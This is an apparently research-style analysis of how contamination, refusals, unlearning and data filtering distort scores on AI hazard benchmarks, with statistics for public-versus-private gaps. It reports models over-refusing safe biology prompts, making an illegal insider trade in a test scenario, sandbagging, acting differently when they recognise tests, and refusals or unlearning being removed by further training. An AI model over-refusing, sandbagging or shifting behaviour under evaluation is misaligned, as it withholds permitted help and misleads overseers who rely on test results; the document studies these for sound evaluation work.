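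The same mistake is easy to make on a hazard test with few experts. Suppose an owner wants private questions that 40% of virologists can answer, to match the public ones. The owner tries each new question on five virologists and keeps those that two of them answer correctly. If the new questions are harder on average, with a typical success rate of 20%, many of the selected questions will have true success rates of only 20% or 30% and will have reached 40% by luck. The owner would believe that the splits match, and every model would show a positive gap. Collecting a second round of human scores on the selected questions would expose the error.

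### Item response theory

Exam boards often have to compare candidates who sat different papers. Item response theory does this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))).

Here θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty, both on the same logit scale. The discrimination a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a_j is 1, a model one logit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

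Under the equation, the same difference in difficulty produces a different score gap depending on the model's ability. Suppose that the public questions have a difficulty of 0, the private ones have a difficulty of 1, and a is 1 for every question. A model with an ability of 0.5 would score 62% on the public split and 38% on the private one, a gap of 24 points. A model with an ability of 4 would score 98% and 95%, a gap of 3 points. So a placebo gap from an old, weak model can be badly wrong for a new, strong one. With difficulty estimates for every question, testers can calculate what the gap should be at the new model's ability.

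Those estimates have to come from models that haven't seen the public questions. If the models had memorised them, the public questions would look easier than they are, and the auditor would mistake the effect of memorisation for a difference in difficulty. Braun recommends using models that predate the test or whose training data someone has checked, but points out that this assumes those models are uncontaminated, which is what the auditor is trying to establish about the model being tested.

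*GIM* avoids the problem because Meta's team tested its models while all 820 problems were still private. The team later published 615 and kept 205 private, so any gap between those models' public and private scores is a placebo gap. Using a version of the equation that handles partial credit and corrects for the leniency of the five AI judges that marked the answers, the team estimated each model's ability once from the public problems and once from the private ones. People selected the 205 private problems, so the split isn't guaranteed to be random, but the spread of difficulty looks almost the same in both groups.

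The correlation of 0.97 between the two ability estimates is weaker evidence of equal difficulty than it looks. It would stay the same if every private problem became harder by the same amount. The ability estimates also already account for each problem's difficulty. The fitting procedure sets the difficulties so that public and private abilities, averaged over the models it uses, come out nearly equal no matter how much the two groups of problems differ. The correlation does show that the public and private problems rank clean models in almost the same order.

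GIM's most useful result for later comparisons is how much public and private abilities differed within individual clean models. The difference exceeded about 0.13 logits for half of the 47 model configurations and 0.45 for the most extreme 5%. On a question with a discrimination of 1 that a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, those differences amount to about 3 and 11 points. Exposure produced gaps of 3 to 6 points in the planted-leak experiments, so a leak with that effect could be mistaken for ordinary variation on this test.

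An appendix to *GIM* describes these differences as small, with even the 95th percentile at about one standard error. The leaderboard's figures don't match that description. Its 95% intervals of about ±0.05 logits imply a standard error of 0.025 for a model's overall ability. Allowing for the smaller number of problems in each split, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, less than half the typical difference. The published errors are probably too small, because the formula treats five judges' marks for the same answer as independent. Meta's team plans to flag any future model whose difference exceeds two standard errors. With a standard error of about 0.06, that rule would have flagged about half of the clean models. A threshold of about 0.45 logits, based on the clean models' actual spread, would cause far fewer false alarms but would miss smaller leaks.

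The comparison could also become less reliable over time. Meta's team may retire public problems that models have memorised and then recalculate the difficulties. Removing problems from only one split would change the balance between the splits, and recalculating with newer models would make problems those models had already seen look easier than they are. Keeping the original, uncontaminated estimates for the remaining problems would avoid this distortion of the difficulties.

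### Reserving a matched set

Braun proposes that test builders set aside a randomly chosen part of each test from the start. The owner can later release this part separately, or share it on request with people who agree not to pass it on. Auditors then have a comparison set that differs from the public one only by chance, so nobody has to commission new questions years later and argue about whether they match the originals. Braun also wants owners to document how they built the questions, so that outsiders can check any comparison set against the original.

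*GIM*'s problems took about 11 hours of work each, so writing another 205 from scratch would take more than 2,200 hours, and the new problems would come from different writers after models had changed. Drawing 205 at random from a finished pool takes almost no work. An owner who reserves a set can also run a range of current models on all the problems just before publication, which provides a placebo gap to go with the random split.

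The owner of a hazard test may publish the harmless questions and withhold those whose answers would help an attacker most. That may be the right decision for safety, but it means the split isn't random. The withheld questions are likely to be harder, since they tend to depend on know-how that few people have written down. Models are also likely to refuse them more often, so the error from refusals no longer cancels out when the private score is subtracted from the public one.

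Suppose a model could answer 60% of the questions in either split and has seen none of them. It refuses 5% of the public questions and 30% of the private ones, which are more sensitive, and each refusal counts as a wrong answer. If it refuses hard and easy questions equally often, it scores 57% on the public split and 42% on the private one. Both scores understate what the model can do, the private one by more. Someone making the common inference would wrongly attribute the 15-point gap to memorisation and take 42% as the accurate score.

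A placebo gap fixes this only if the older model refuses as often as the newer one. If the newer model has the same ability but refuses half of the sensitive questions, its private score falls to 30% and its gap grows to 27 points. Subtracting the older model's 15-point gap leaves 12 points that look like the effect of exposure but come entirely from the change in refusals. Testers can avoid this by using versions of both models without refusal training or filters, if the developers provide them.

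Test owners can keep the most dangerous questions secret and still have a random split, as long as they leave those questions out of the comparison. Suppose 100 of a test's 400 questions are too sensitive to publish. The owner sets them aside, then randomly assigns 200 of the remaining questions to the public split and 100 to the private one. The gap between the scores on those two splits shows the net effect of exposure, though chance and leakage can affect it. The score on the 100 sensitive questions may still be the best single measure of the hazard.

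## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Even when a test's owner divides the questions at random, chance can produce a gap between the public and private scores. Many hazard tests have so few questions that chance can create a larger gap than any plausible effect of exposure would.

### The standard error of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. The standard error of a score is how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another. For a model that correctly answers a share p of n questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

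The public and private splits contain different questions, so the squares of their standard errors add:

SE(gap) = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors.

In a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the government institutes now called CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, reported results on a British set of 15 public and 32 private hacking tasks. For a model with a 60% success rate on both,

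SE = √(0.24/15 + 0.24/32) = √(0.0160 + 0.0075) = 0.153,

and the 95% interval is about ±30 points. A single public task is worth 6.7 points of the public score, which is more than most of the gaps in the planted-leak experiments.

Some biology tests are larger but lopsided. With 108 public and 27 private questions, again at 60%,

SE = √(0.24/108 + 0.24/27) = √(0.0022 + 0.0089) = 0.105,

which gives about ±21 points. The 27 private questions account for four-fifths of the variance (the squared standard error). If the owner published an unlimited number of extra questions, the interval would shrink only to about ±18. Dividing the same 135 questions evenly would do better, at about ±17.

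With 500 questions in each split and a 70% success rate,

SE = √(0.21/500 + 0.21/500) = 0.029,

or about ±6 points.

The first two intervals are probably too narrow because they are based on a normal distribution of chance errors, which is a poor approximation for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that in simulated 100-question tests, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate.

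The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but all 15 public tasks in the British set came from one hacking competition, CSAW. Tasks from a single source tend to resemble one another, so each adds less new information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by repeatedly drawing small tests from larger ones. Scores on 100 school maths problems varied by 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The effect was smaller for 40 programming tasks, where scores varied by 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random and by 9.0 when they all came from two software projects.

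Survey statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how alike those questions are. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.037 for the programming tasks. If ρ were the same for the CSAW tasks, the variance of the public score would be 1.52 times as large, and the interval for the gap would widen from ±30 to ±35 points. The real ρ could be quite different, and nobody can estimate it from 15 tasks that all come from one source.

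### How many questions a small gap needs

Power is the chance that a test will give a statistically significant result, meaning a 95% interval that excludes zero, when there is a real effect of a given size. According to Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, a test has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. To detect a 5-point gap that reliably, the standard error must be 5/2.8 = 1.79 points. At a 60% success rate, the number of questions needed in each split is

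n = 2 × 0.24 / 0.0179² ≈ 1,500.

The two splits together would need 3,000 questions. Each *GIM* problem took 11 hours of work, so writing 3,000 questions at that rate would take 33,000 hours.

The same rule gives the smallest gap that an existing test can detect with 80% power. This is about 43 points for 15 and 32 tasks, 30 points for 108 and 27 questions, and 8 points for 500 and 500. Finding no significant gap on a small test is therefore very little evidence about exposure.

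### Why more attempts don't help much

Running a model again costs far less than writing a new task, so testers often make several attempts at each one. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (B + W/K)/n.

B is the variation between questions, because some are easier for a model than others. W is the average variation within a question, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. K is the number of attempts. More attempts shrink W/K towards zero but don't change B. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and notes that testers can't reduce the data noise of a fixed set of questions.

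The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how the model's success rates are spread across questions. In Miller's example, where they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts cut it by two-thirds. Repetition helps less on hacking tasks because a model tends to solve a given task either every time or never. The American half of the o1 test gave the model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. The model never solved 22 of the tasks, and it solved about a dozen every time.

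US AISI and UK AISI give o1's average success rate as 34.5%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. One attempt per task would have given a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the other 360 attempts reduced it by only 0.4 points. Wrongly treating all 400 attempts as independent would have given a standard error of 2.4 points, making the score look three times as precise as it was. If the same were true of the British tasks, ten attempts at each would narrow the interval for the gap from ±30 points to about ±28.

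Switching to pass@10 doesn't help either. On that measure o1 scored 45%, with a standard error of 8.0 points.

If the model attempts each task enough times, the tester can measure both scores almost exactly, but the gap will still partly reflect luck in which tasks went into which split. That luck is a problem when testing for exposure, where the tester wants to know whether the model did better on the public tasks because they were public. The exact gap would be enough only for a tester who cared about these particular tasks and no others. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a test's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second.

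### Why more models don't help much either

Testing many models does not make up for a shortage of questions if every model takes the same public and private sets. If the public set happens to get slightly more of the tasks that models find easy, nearly all the models will show a positive gap. In MCP-Atlas, for example, Bandi and colleagues found positive gaps for 19 of 20 models. If the signs were 20 independent coin tosses, 19 or more heads would come up about once in 50,000 tries, but the signs were not independent because every model took the same two sets of questions.

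The size of this effect depends on how strongly models agree about which questions are hard. Suppose that results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5 between any two models, a value Miller uses for illustration. The gaps then have the same correlation. With M models, the variance of their average gap is

SE² × (0.5 + 0.5/M),

where SE is the standard error of one model's gap. For 20 models the bracket equals 0.525, so the average is about as precise as the average of two independent tests. Another thousand models would barely change it.

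The count of positive gaps is even less informative. If the correlation is exactly 0.5 and there is no real difference between the splits, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance of 19 or more is 2 in 21, or nearly 10%. Independent confirmation would require a new set of questions, or at least a new random division of a pool that is still entirely private.

### Comparing one model's gap with another's

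Because all the models share the same questions, a tester can subtract one model's gap from another's to remove much of the luck in the split. Using the earlier symbols, and writing A and B for the two models,

gap(A) − gap(B) = [d(A) − d(B)] + [m − s − l](A) − [m − s − l](B).

If the public questions are easier by the same number of points for both models, the first bracket is zero. Suppose an older model with no exposure scores 60% on the public questions and 54% on the private ones, while a newer model scores 70% and 60%. The gaps are 6 and 10 points, which leaves 4 points that exposure might explain. The placebo correction makes this kind of comparison, with a clean model as B. If both models have seen the public questions, the subtraction also removes the exposure effect they share, so two equally contaminated models would appear clean.

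In *ConStat*, Dekoninck and colleagues also used a group of reference models for comparison, which they checked for contamination. For most of their tests, they used a second test of the same skill, such as MathQA for the school maths test GSM8K.

Subtracting one model's results from the other's can also reduce the noise. The tester calculates the difference between the two models' results on each question, then compares the average difference on the public split with the average on the private split. If the models have similar success rates and their results have correlation r, the standard error of this comparison is √(2(1 − r)) times that of a single gap. At a correlation of 0.5 the two standard errors are equal, and at 0.8 the comparison's is 37% smaller. In the example with gaps of 6 and 10 points, 500 questions per split and a correlation of 0.5 would give an interval of about ±6 points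 around the 4-point difference.

Published reports often give only total scores, which are not enough to calculate the correlation. An outsider who assumes the correlation is zero has to multiply the interval for a single gap by 1.41, which gives about ±42 points with 15 and 32 tasks.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Under the item response equation, the same difference in difficulty can lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. When this happens, the comparison between models fails. The table shows two invented models, neither of which has seen any of the questions.

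| | Public score | Private score | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Weaker model | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 |

In percentage points, the weaker model's gap is larger by an unexplained 10 points, which a tester might attribute to memorisation. In log-odds, the two models' gaps are equal. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so the stronger model's scores of 90% and 80% become odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the weaker model's scores of 60% and 40% become 1.5 to 1 and 0.67 to 1. Both models' odds are 2.25 times as high on the public split, so each gap is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81, and subtracting one from the other correctly gives zero.

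Log-odds remove the problem only if the tasks within each split are about equally hard. Suppose 80% of the public tasks are easy and 20% are hard, while 40% of the private tasks are easy and 60% are hard. A strong model solves 95% of the easy tasks and 85% of the hard ones, so it scores 93% on the public split and 89% on the private split. A weak model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so it scores 76% and 48%. The gaps are 4 and 28 points, or 0.50 and 1.23 in log-odds. The weak model still looks contaminated, although neither model has been exposed to the tasks. Comparing the splits separately for easy and hard tasks would show no gap for either model.

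Real hacking tasks vary this much in difficulty. US AISI and UK AISI found that all the models they tested on Cybench were more likely to succeed on the tasks that human teams had solved fastest. The human solve times ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. Evaluators comparing a strong model with a weak one on such tasks therefore need either to estimate the difficulty of each task or to use a reference model about as capable as the one under suspicion.

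Changing the scale also does not make a small test more precise. With 15 tasks in one set, 32 in the other and a 60% success rate, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±1.25 in log-odds, a margin larger than the 0.81 gap in the table.

### Ceilings and floors

When a model solves every public task, the gap is the share of private tasks that it fails, so it cannot be negative. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had solved all 35 Cybench tasks it tried, in all ten attempts at each. The company concluded that the test was no longer informative enough about the abilities of leading models.

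The card's other results show that models with the same perfect score on one test can differ in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100% on Cybench, but on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. A public score of 100% can't understate a model's success on the test's own tasks, so its error is zero or positive. But it may still understate the hazard, because the test has no tasks hard enough to show what else the model can do.

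A ceiling also limits how many points memorisation can add, so the gap will tend to shrink as models improve, even if every new model has memorised all the public answers. Someone who tracks the gap over several years could mistake this for a fall in contamination.

For a score of 35 out of 35, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend runs from about 90% to 100%. The log-odds of a perfect score are also infinite. Analysts can avoid this by adding 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures, but then a single task can change the result considerably. With this adjustment, 35 successes out of 35 give log-odds of 4.3, while 34 out of 35 give 3.1.

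Floors cause the opposite problem. o1 solved none of the British tasks on planning and carrying out a cyber attack that were at or above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If a model scores zero on both splits, the gap is zero whatever the cause. Training a model to refuse known questions can't lower a score that is already zero, so a suppression effect would be invisible. A public score of zero also rules out a positive gap.

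### How often the sign is wrong

Suppose that the true gap, the one a tester would find with an unlimited supply of similar questions, is +5 points. The chance that a test of limited size gives a negative gap is approximately

Φ(−5/SE),

where SE is in percentage points and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For 15 and 32 tasks this is Φ(−5/15.3) = Φ(−0.33), or 37%. The table gives the result for all three sizes, with the same success rates as before.

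| Public and private questions | Standard error | Chance of the wrong sign | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 32 | 15.3 points | 37% | 6% | 18% |
| 108 and 27 | 10.5 points | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| 500 and 500 | 2.9 points | 4% | 41% | less than 0.1% |

For the smallest test, the gap's sign is only a little more reliable than a coin toss. These percentages assume that the true gap is +5. The chance that an observed sign is wrong also depends on how common positive and negative gaps are, which nobody knows for hazard tests.

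A statistically significant gap can still be misleading when the estimate is noisy. Gelman and Carlin call a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S error, and warn that significant results from noisy studies also exaggerate the size of the effect. With 15 and 32 tasks, a gap must exceed 30 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant result would be at least six times the true size, and nearly one in five would have the wrong sign.

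Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which attractive parents appeared to be 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. Other research suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, 19% of statistically significant results from a survey that size would have the wrong sign.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these calculations and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size that matters. A tester might decide that only gaps above 5 points are worth acting on, and require the whole 95% interval to lie above 5. The observed gap would then have to exceed about 35 points with 15 tasks in one split and 32 in the other, or about 11 points with 500 in each. The largest gap in MCP-Atlas, 9.6 points, would be too small.

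## Testing whether publication has lowered scores

A developer may have several reasons to want a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, though it has no reason to want one on a maths test. If the bioweapons questions are published, the developer can try to lower its score on those specific questions.

Scores could fall because a developer trains the model to refuse hazardous questions, trains it to lose the knowledge behind them, or removes hazardous text from its training data. They could also fall because the model detects that it is being tested and answers differently. Any of these can lower scores on the published questions only, which gives a negative gap (suppression), or across the whole subject, which leaves the gap roughly unchanged (shared error).

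A low score is an error only if the model still has the ability. A model that never learned virology has a low unexposed full-effort score, so a low test score is correct. But if the model knows virology and declines to answer, or answers well only after some unrelated training, the test has missed a hidden ability.

### Training a model to refuse

A model that refuses to answer can score far below its ability. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it several biology tests, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. On Gryphon Free Response, which asks for long written answers about biological attacks, the safety-trained model scored 0.0 because it refused. The team then trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model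 kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After a longer run that also taught it biology and web browsing, the model scored above the human expert baseline on the Gryphon questions. Some of that rise was new skill, but the original score of 0.0 had clearly understated the model's ability.

Those refusals seem to have depended on the subject. The team saw substantial refusal only on the Gryphon questions, not on the public ProtocolQA questions about ordinary laboratory work, so publication alone didn't trigger it. But the comparison can't show whether publication makes a model more likely to refuse a question that is already dangerous.

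Models also refuse many questions that aren't dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026) has one set of biology prompts that models should refuse and another that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the first set, 96.4%, but scored only 76.3% on the second, about 20 points below many other models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished dangerous prompts from safe ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that, across models, refusals of routine tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with refusals of harmful tasks written to avoid obvious warning words. LatchBio blames surface wording, such as the word "pathogen", though the correlation could also arise if some models are more cautious than others. Refusals this broad should lower private scores as well as public ones.

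The closest published case to suppression of known questions involves guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach the main model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on published prompts and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. A filter that performed like Qwen3Guard on a hazard test would block most of the public questions and let most of the private ones through, giving the model behind it a large negative gap.

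Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the published prompts, but the published and new prompts also differ in difficulty. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or academic work, which makes it harder to spot. The public group also seems to include about 500 harmless conversations, which a guardrail gets right by letting them through. Nobody can tell how much of the 57-point drop comes from exposure without a placebo gap from guardrails older than the published prompts.

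*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models themselves. Near-complete refusal reduced the predicted biological risk when a benchmark's questions kept their original wording, but this protection disappeared when the questions were adversarially reworded. But such rewordings are designed to get past refusals, so they would probably work on private questions too.

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a study by Aithos, found the opposite of suppression. It used a scenario, first published in November 2023, in which an AI assistant can trade on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 rewordings and ran each one 100 times. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in about 85% of runs with the published wording but almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording and close to none with much shorter or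 much longer versions. A similar increase in compliance on a hazard test would raise the public score.

Aithos suspects that exposure made the problem worse, because both models' training data come from after the scenario was published. But Claude Haiku 3, which should never have seen the scenario, also misbehaved most on wordings close to the published one. Qwen 3 did about as badly on rewordings of similar length. So the prompt's length and structure may explain much of the effect.

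### Unlearning tuned to WMDP

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Researchers usually measure it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues released in March 2024. They also released collections of documents for models to forget, and the biology collection includes papers that the question writers used. Their unlearning method already brought scores close to the 25% that guessing would give. Researchers still use the same questions, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) reports near-chance scores on all three subjects.

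This arrangement could easily produce suppression. Someone who develops an unlearning method by watching the WMDP score will favour changes that lower it, whether they remove the knowledge or only spoil the model's answers to the WMDP questions. Either can produce a near-chance score on the public questions, so that score doesn't show which one happened.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested facts about 200 well-known people and found that models often forget a fact only in the form used for unlearning and largely retain it in other forms. If this also happens with hazardous knowledge, a model that fails WMDP's multiple-choice questions might do well on a private test with written answers, which would give a negative gap.

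*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found that unlearning on WMDP works nearly as well with about 5% of the forget documents as with all of them, and that keywords taken from those documents produce most of the effect. A method that reacts to a few technical words would presumably disrupt answers to any question that contains them, including private ones.

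*SHRED* (2026) searched the forget documents for long words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. Much of the cyber test therefore depends on knowledge from elsewhere, so a method that trains on these documents and still lowers the cyber score to chance has probably damaged knowledge beyond what they contain.

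A very low public score can also reveal the damage without any private questions. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read a sample of 128 WMDP cyber questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it then guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its 58% on the harmless ones, it would score

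(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

If the model answered every harmless question correctly, it would score about 37%. A score of 25% therefore suggests that unlearning has also damaged its basic computing knowledge or its ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

The more direct check is to score the model on questions that played no part in the unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) keeps its training and test questions strictly apart. Some test questions reverse the original ones, and others require several steps of reasoning from the forgotten facts. But the topics are historical events and cases involving public figures. There seems to be no equivalent with a random split for hazardous knowledge.

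### Whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Much of the knowledge that unlearning appears to remove is still in the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and reversed every one. Further training was especially effective at reversing them.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that such attacks may teach the model the answers again, in which case a recovered score doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge. An earlier design, from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), deals with this problem. Researchers divide the facts at random into five groups, retrain the unlearned model on four, and test it on the fifth. Because the facts are independent, retraining on four groups can't teach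 the model the fifth, so any recovery there must come from knowledge the model still had.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a different control. It tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. Further training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, soon removed the protection. The same articles did not raise the scores of models that had never learned the dangerous material, so the recovered answers came from knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden, not from WikiText.

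A low score after unlearning is a poor guide to the danger of an open-weight model, because an attacker could restore the knowledge, possibly by accident while adapting the model for something else. Further training can also inflate scores. When Wallace and colleagues looked for the worst that gpt-oss could do, they included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in its training data, so a WMDP score for that model would be too high.

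### Removing text before training

The models that never learned the material came from the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the data. They used another AI model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the WMDP biology papers. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In the last stage of training, the weak filter used a classifier to restore documents judged harmless.

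| WMDP biology questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| Questions that other models could guess from the options alone | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Remaining questions | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Each answer scored separately, without showing the options | 36% | 24% | 27% |

The second row covers the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other models got right without seeing the question. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the whole test. The filtered models lost the most on the 405 guessable questions, perhaps because guessing well also requires some familiarity with biology. On the last measure, which removes many of the clues, they fell to about chance.

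This looks like a real loss. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat papers, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the low scores came only from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests. Practice on nearly 100,000 such questions raised the scores of the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered one by about 2 points each, so the gap remained. For these models, a low score is therefore mostly accurate.

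It is less accurate for a model with a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. A full-effort score assumes suitable tools, so a test without search could still understate what such a model can do. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the passage may not need much help from a model.

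Filtering by vocabulary should lower scores across the subject and leave the gap mostly unchanged. But the vocabulary came from WMDP's papers, so the filter might not lower scores on private questions about topics missing from those papers. Publication would then have created a negative gap by guiding the filter, even if the model had never seen a test question. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 new questions, but an AI model wrote these from abstracts in the same collection of papers, so they can't show how far the effect extends beyond that collection.

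Milder filtering may have little effect on scores. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model scored similarly on biology to o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology datasets were not halved.

It is unclear how much hazardous ability models trained on biological sequences lose when data is filtered out. Evo 2's developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers improved some of its hazardous abilities by adding those genomes back. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody can say how much of the loss this reversed, because it isn't known how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*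 adds that testers can sometimes draw out dangerous knowledge that remains in a filtered model.

Removing copies of the test itself from training data prevents memorisation, so a lower score afterwards is closer to the correct one. The score would become too low only if the deleted pages also taught the skill, as a detailed explanation of a hacking challenge might. Test owners sometimes put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their files so that developers can find and delete them, but this works only if developers do so. *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a forum version of the Aithos study, mentions that the insider-trading dataset carried a canary string. If Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 did learn the scenario in training, the string did not keep it out of their training data.

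### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models can detect test-like contexts and that this affects their safety behaviour. Six ways of measuring this ability gave results that barely agreed, so a single "awareness" score is a poor guide to how much a particular test result has shifted.

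The direction of the shift is also unclear. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply when they believe a test measures capabilities. A hazard test that looks like an exam might therefore get fuller answers than one that looks like a check on the model's ethics. In experiments on deliberate underperformance, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that further training on one correct demonstration consistently restored full performance but sometimes also raised honest models' scores.

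Most of the cues that reveal a test, such as multiple-choice options or a planted flag, are the same in public and private questions. If a model recognises a test from these cues, both scores should shift by a similar amount. Recognition would create a gap between the scores only if the model recognised particular published questions, or if the two splits looked different. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary use. Testers could rewrite both splits this way and check whether the scores move together.

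### Which safeguards testers switch off

Many refusals on a commercial service come from system-level safeguards, which are filters around the model that block requests or answers. Evaluators often ask for these filters to be turned off, because a blocked request gives no evidence about the model's skill and an attacker may find a way past the filter. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without them for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese open-weight model with American ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did the same in a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 "to reduce refusals and enable measurement of maximal capabilities".

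CAISI left the refusals that developers had trained into the models active in all its tests. How much these refusals lower a score depends on how dangerous the task sounds. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to write working attacks for ExploitBench, so refusals probably lowered its ExploitBench score only slightly. Biology questions more often sound dangerous in themselves. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, refusal rates remained substantial even in the runs that got past the companies' filters.

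The omission matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Testers of closed models need the developer to provide a version without refusal training, like the "helpful-only" o3 that OpenAI used for comparison in the same study.

Counting refusals and adjusting the score is a weaker substitute, and newer training methods make it weaker still. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method based on whether the model's answer is safe, so the model can give partial help where it would once have refused. On ChatGPT users' prompts that could serve good or bad ends, a GPT-5 model trained this way gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. On a virology test, such a model might explain the general principle but leave out the step needed to earn the mark.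 The tester would record a wrong answer and have no refusal to adjust for.

### The search for a negative gap

No one appears to have traced a negative gap on a published hazard test to exposure. This is only weak evidence against suppression, because hardly anyone seems to have looked for it. Research on contamination mostly concerns inflated scores. Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, likewise say that exposure can make a model seem to generalise better than it does.

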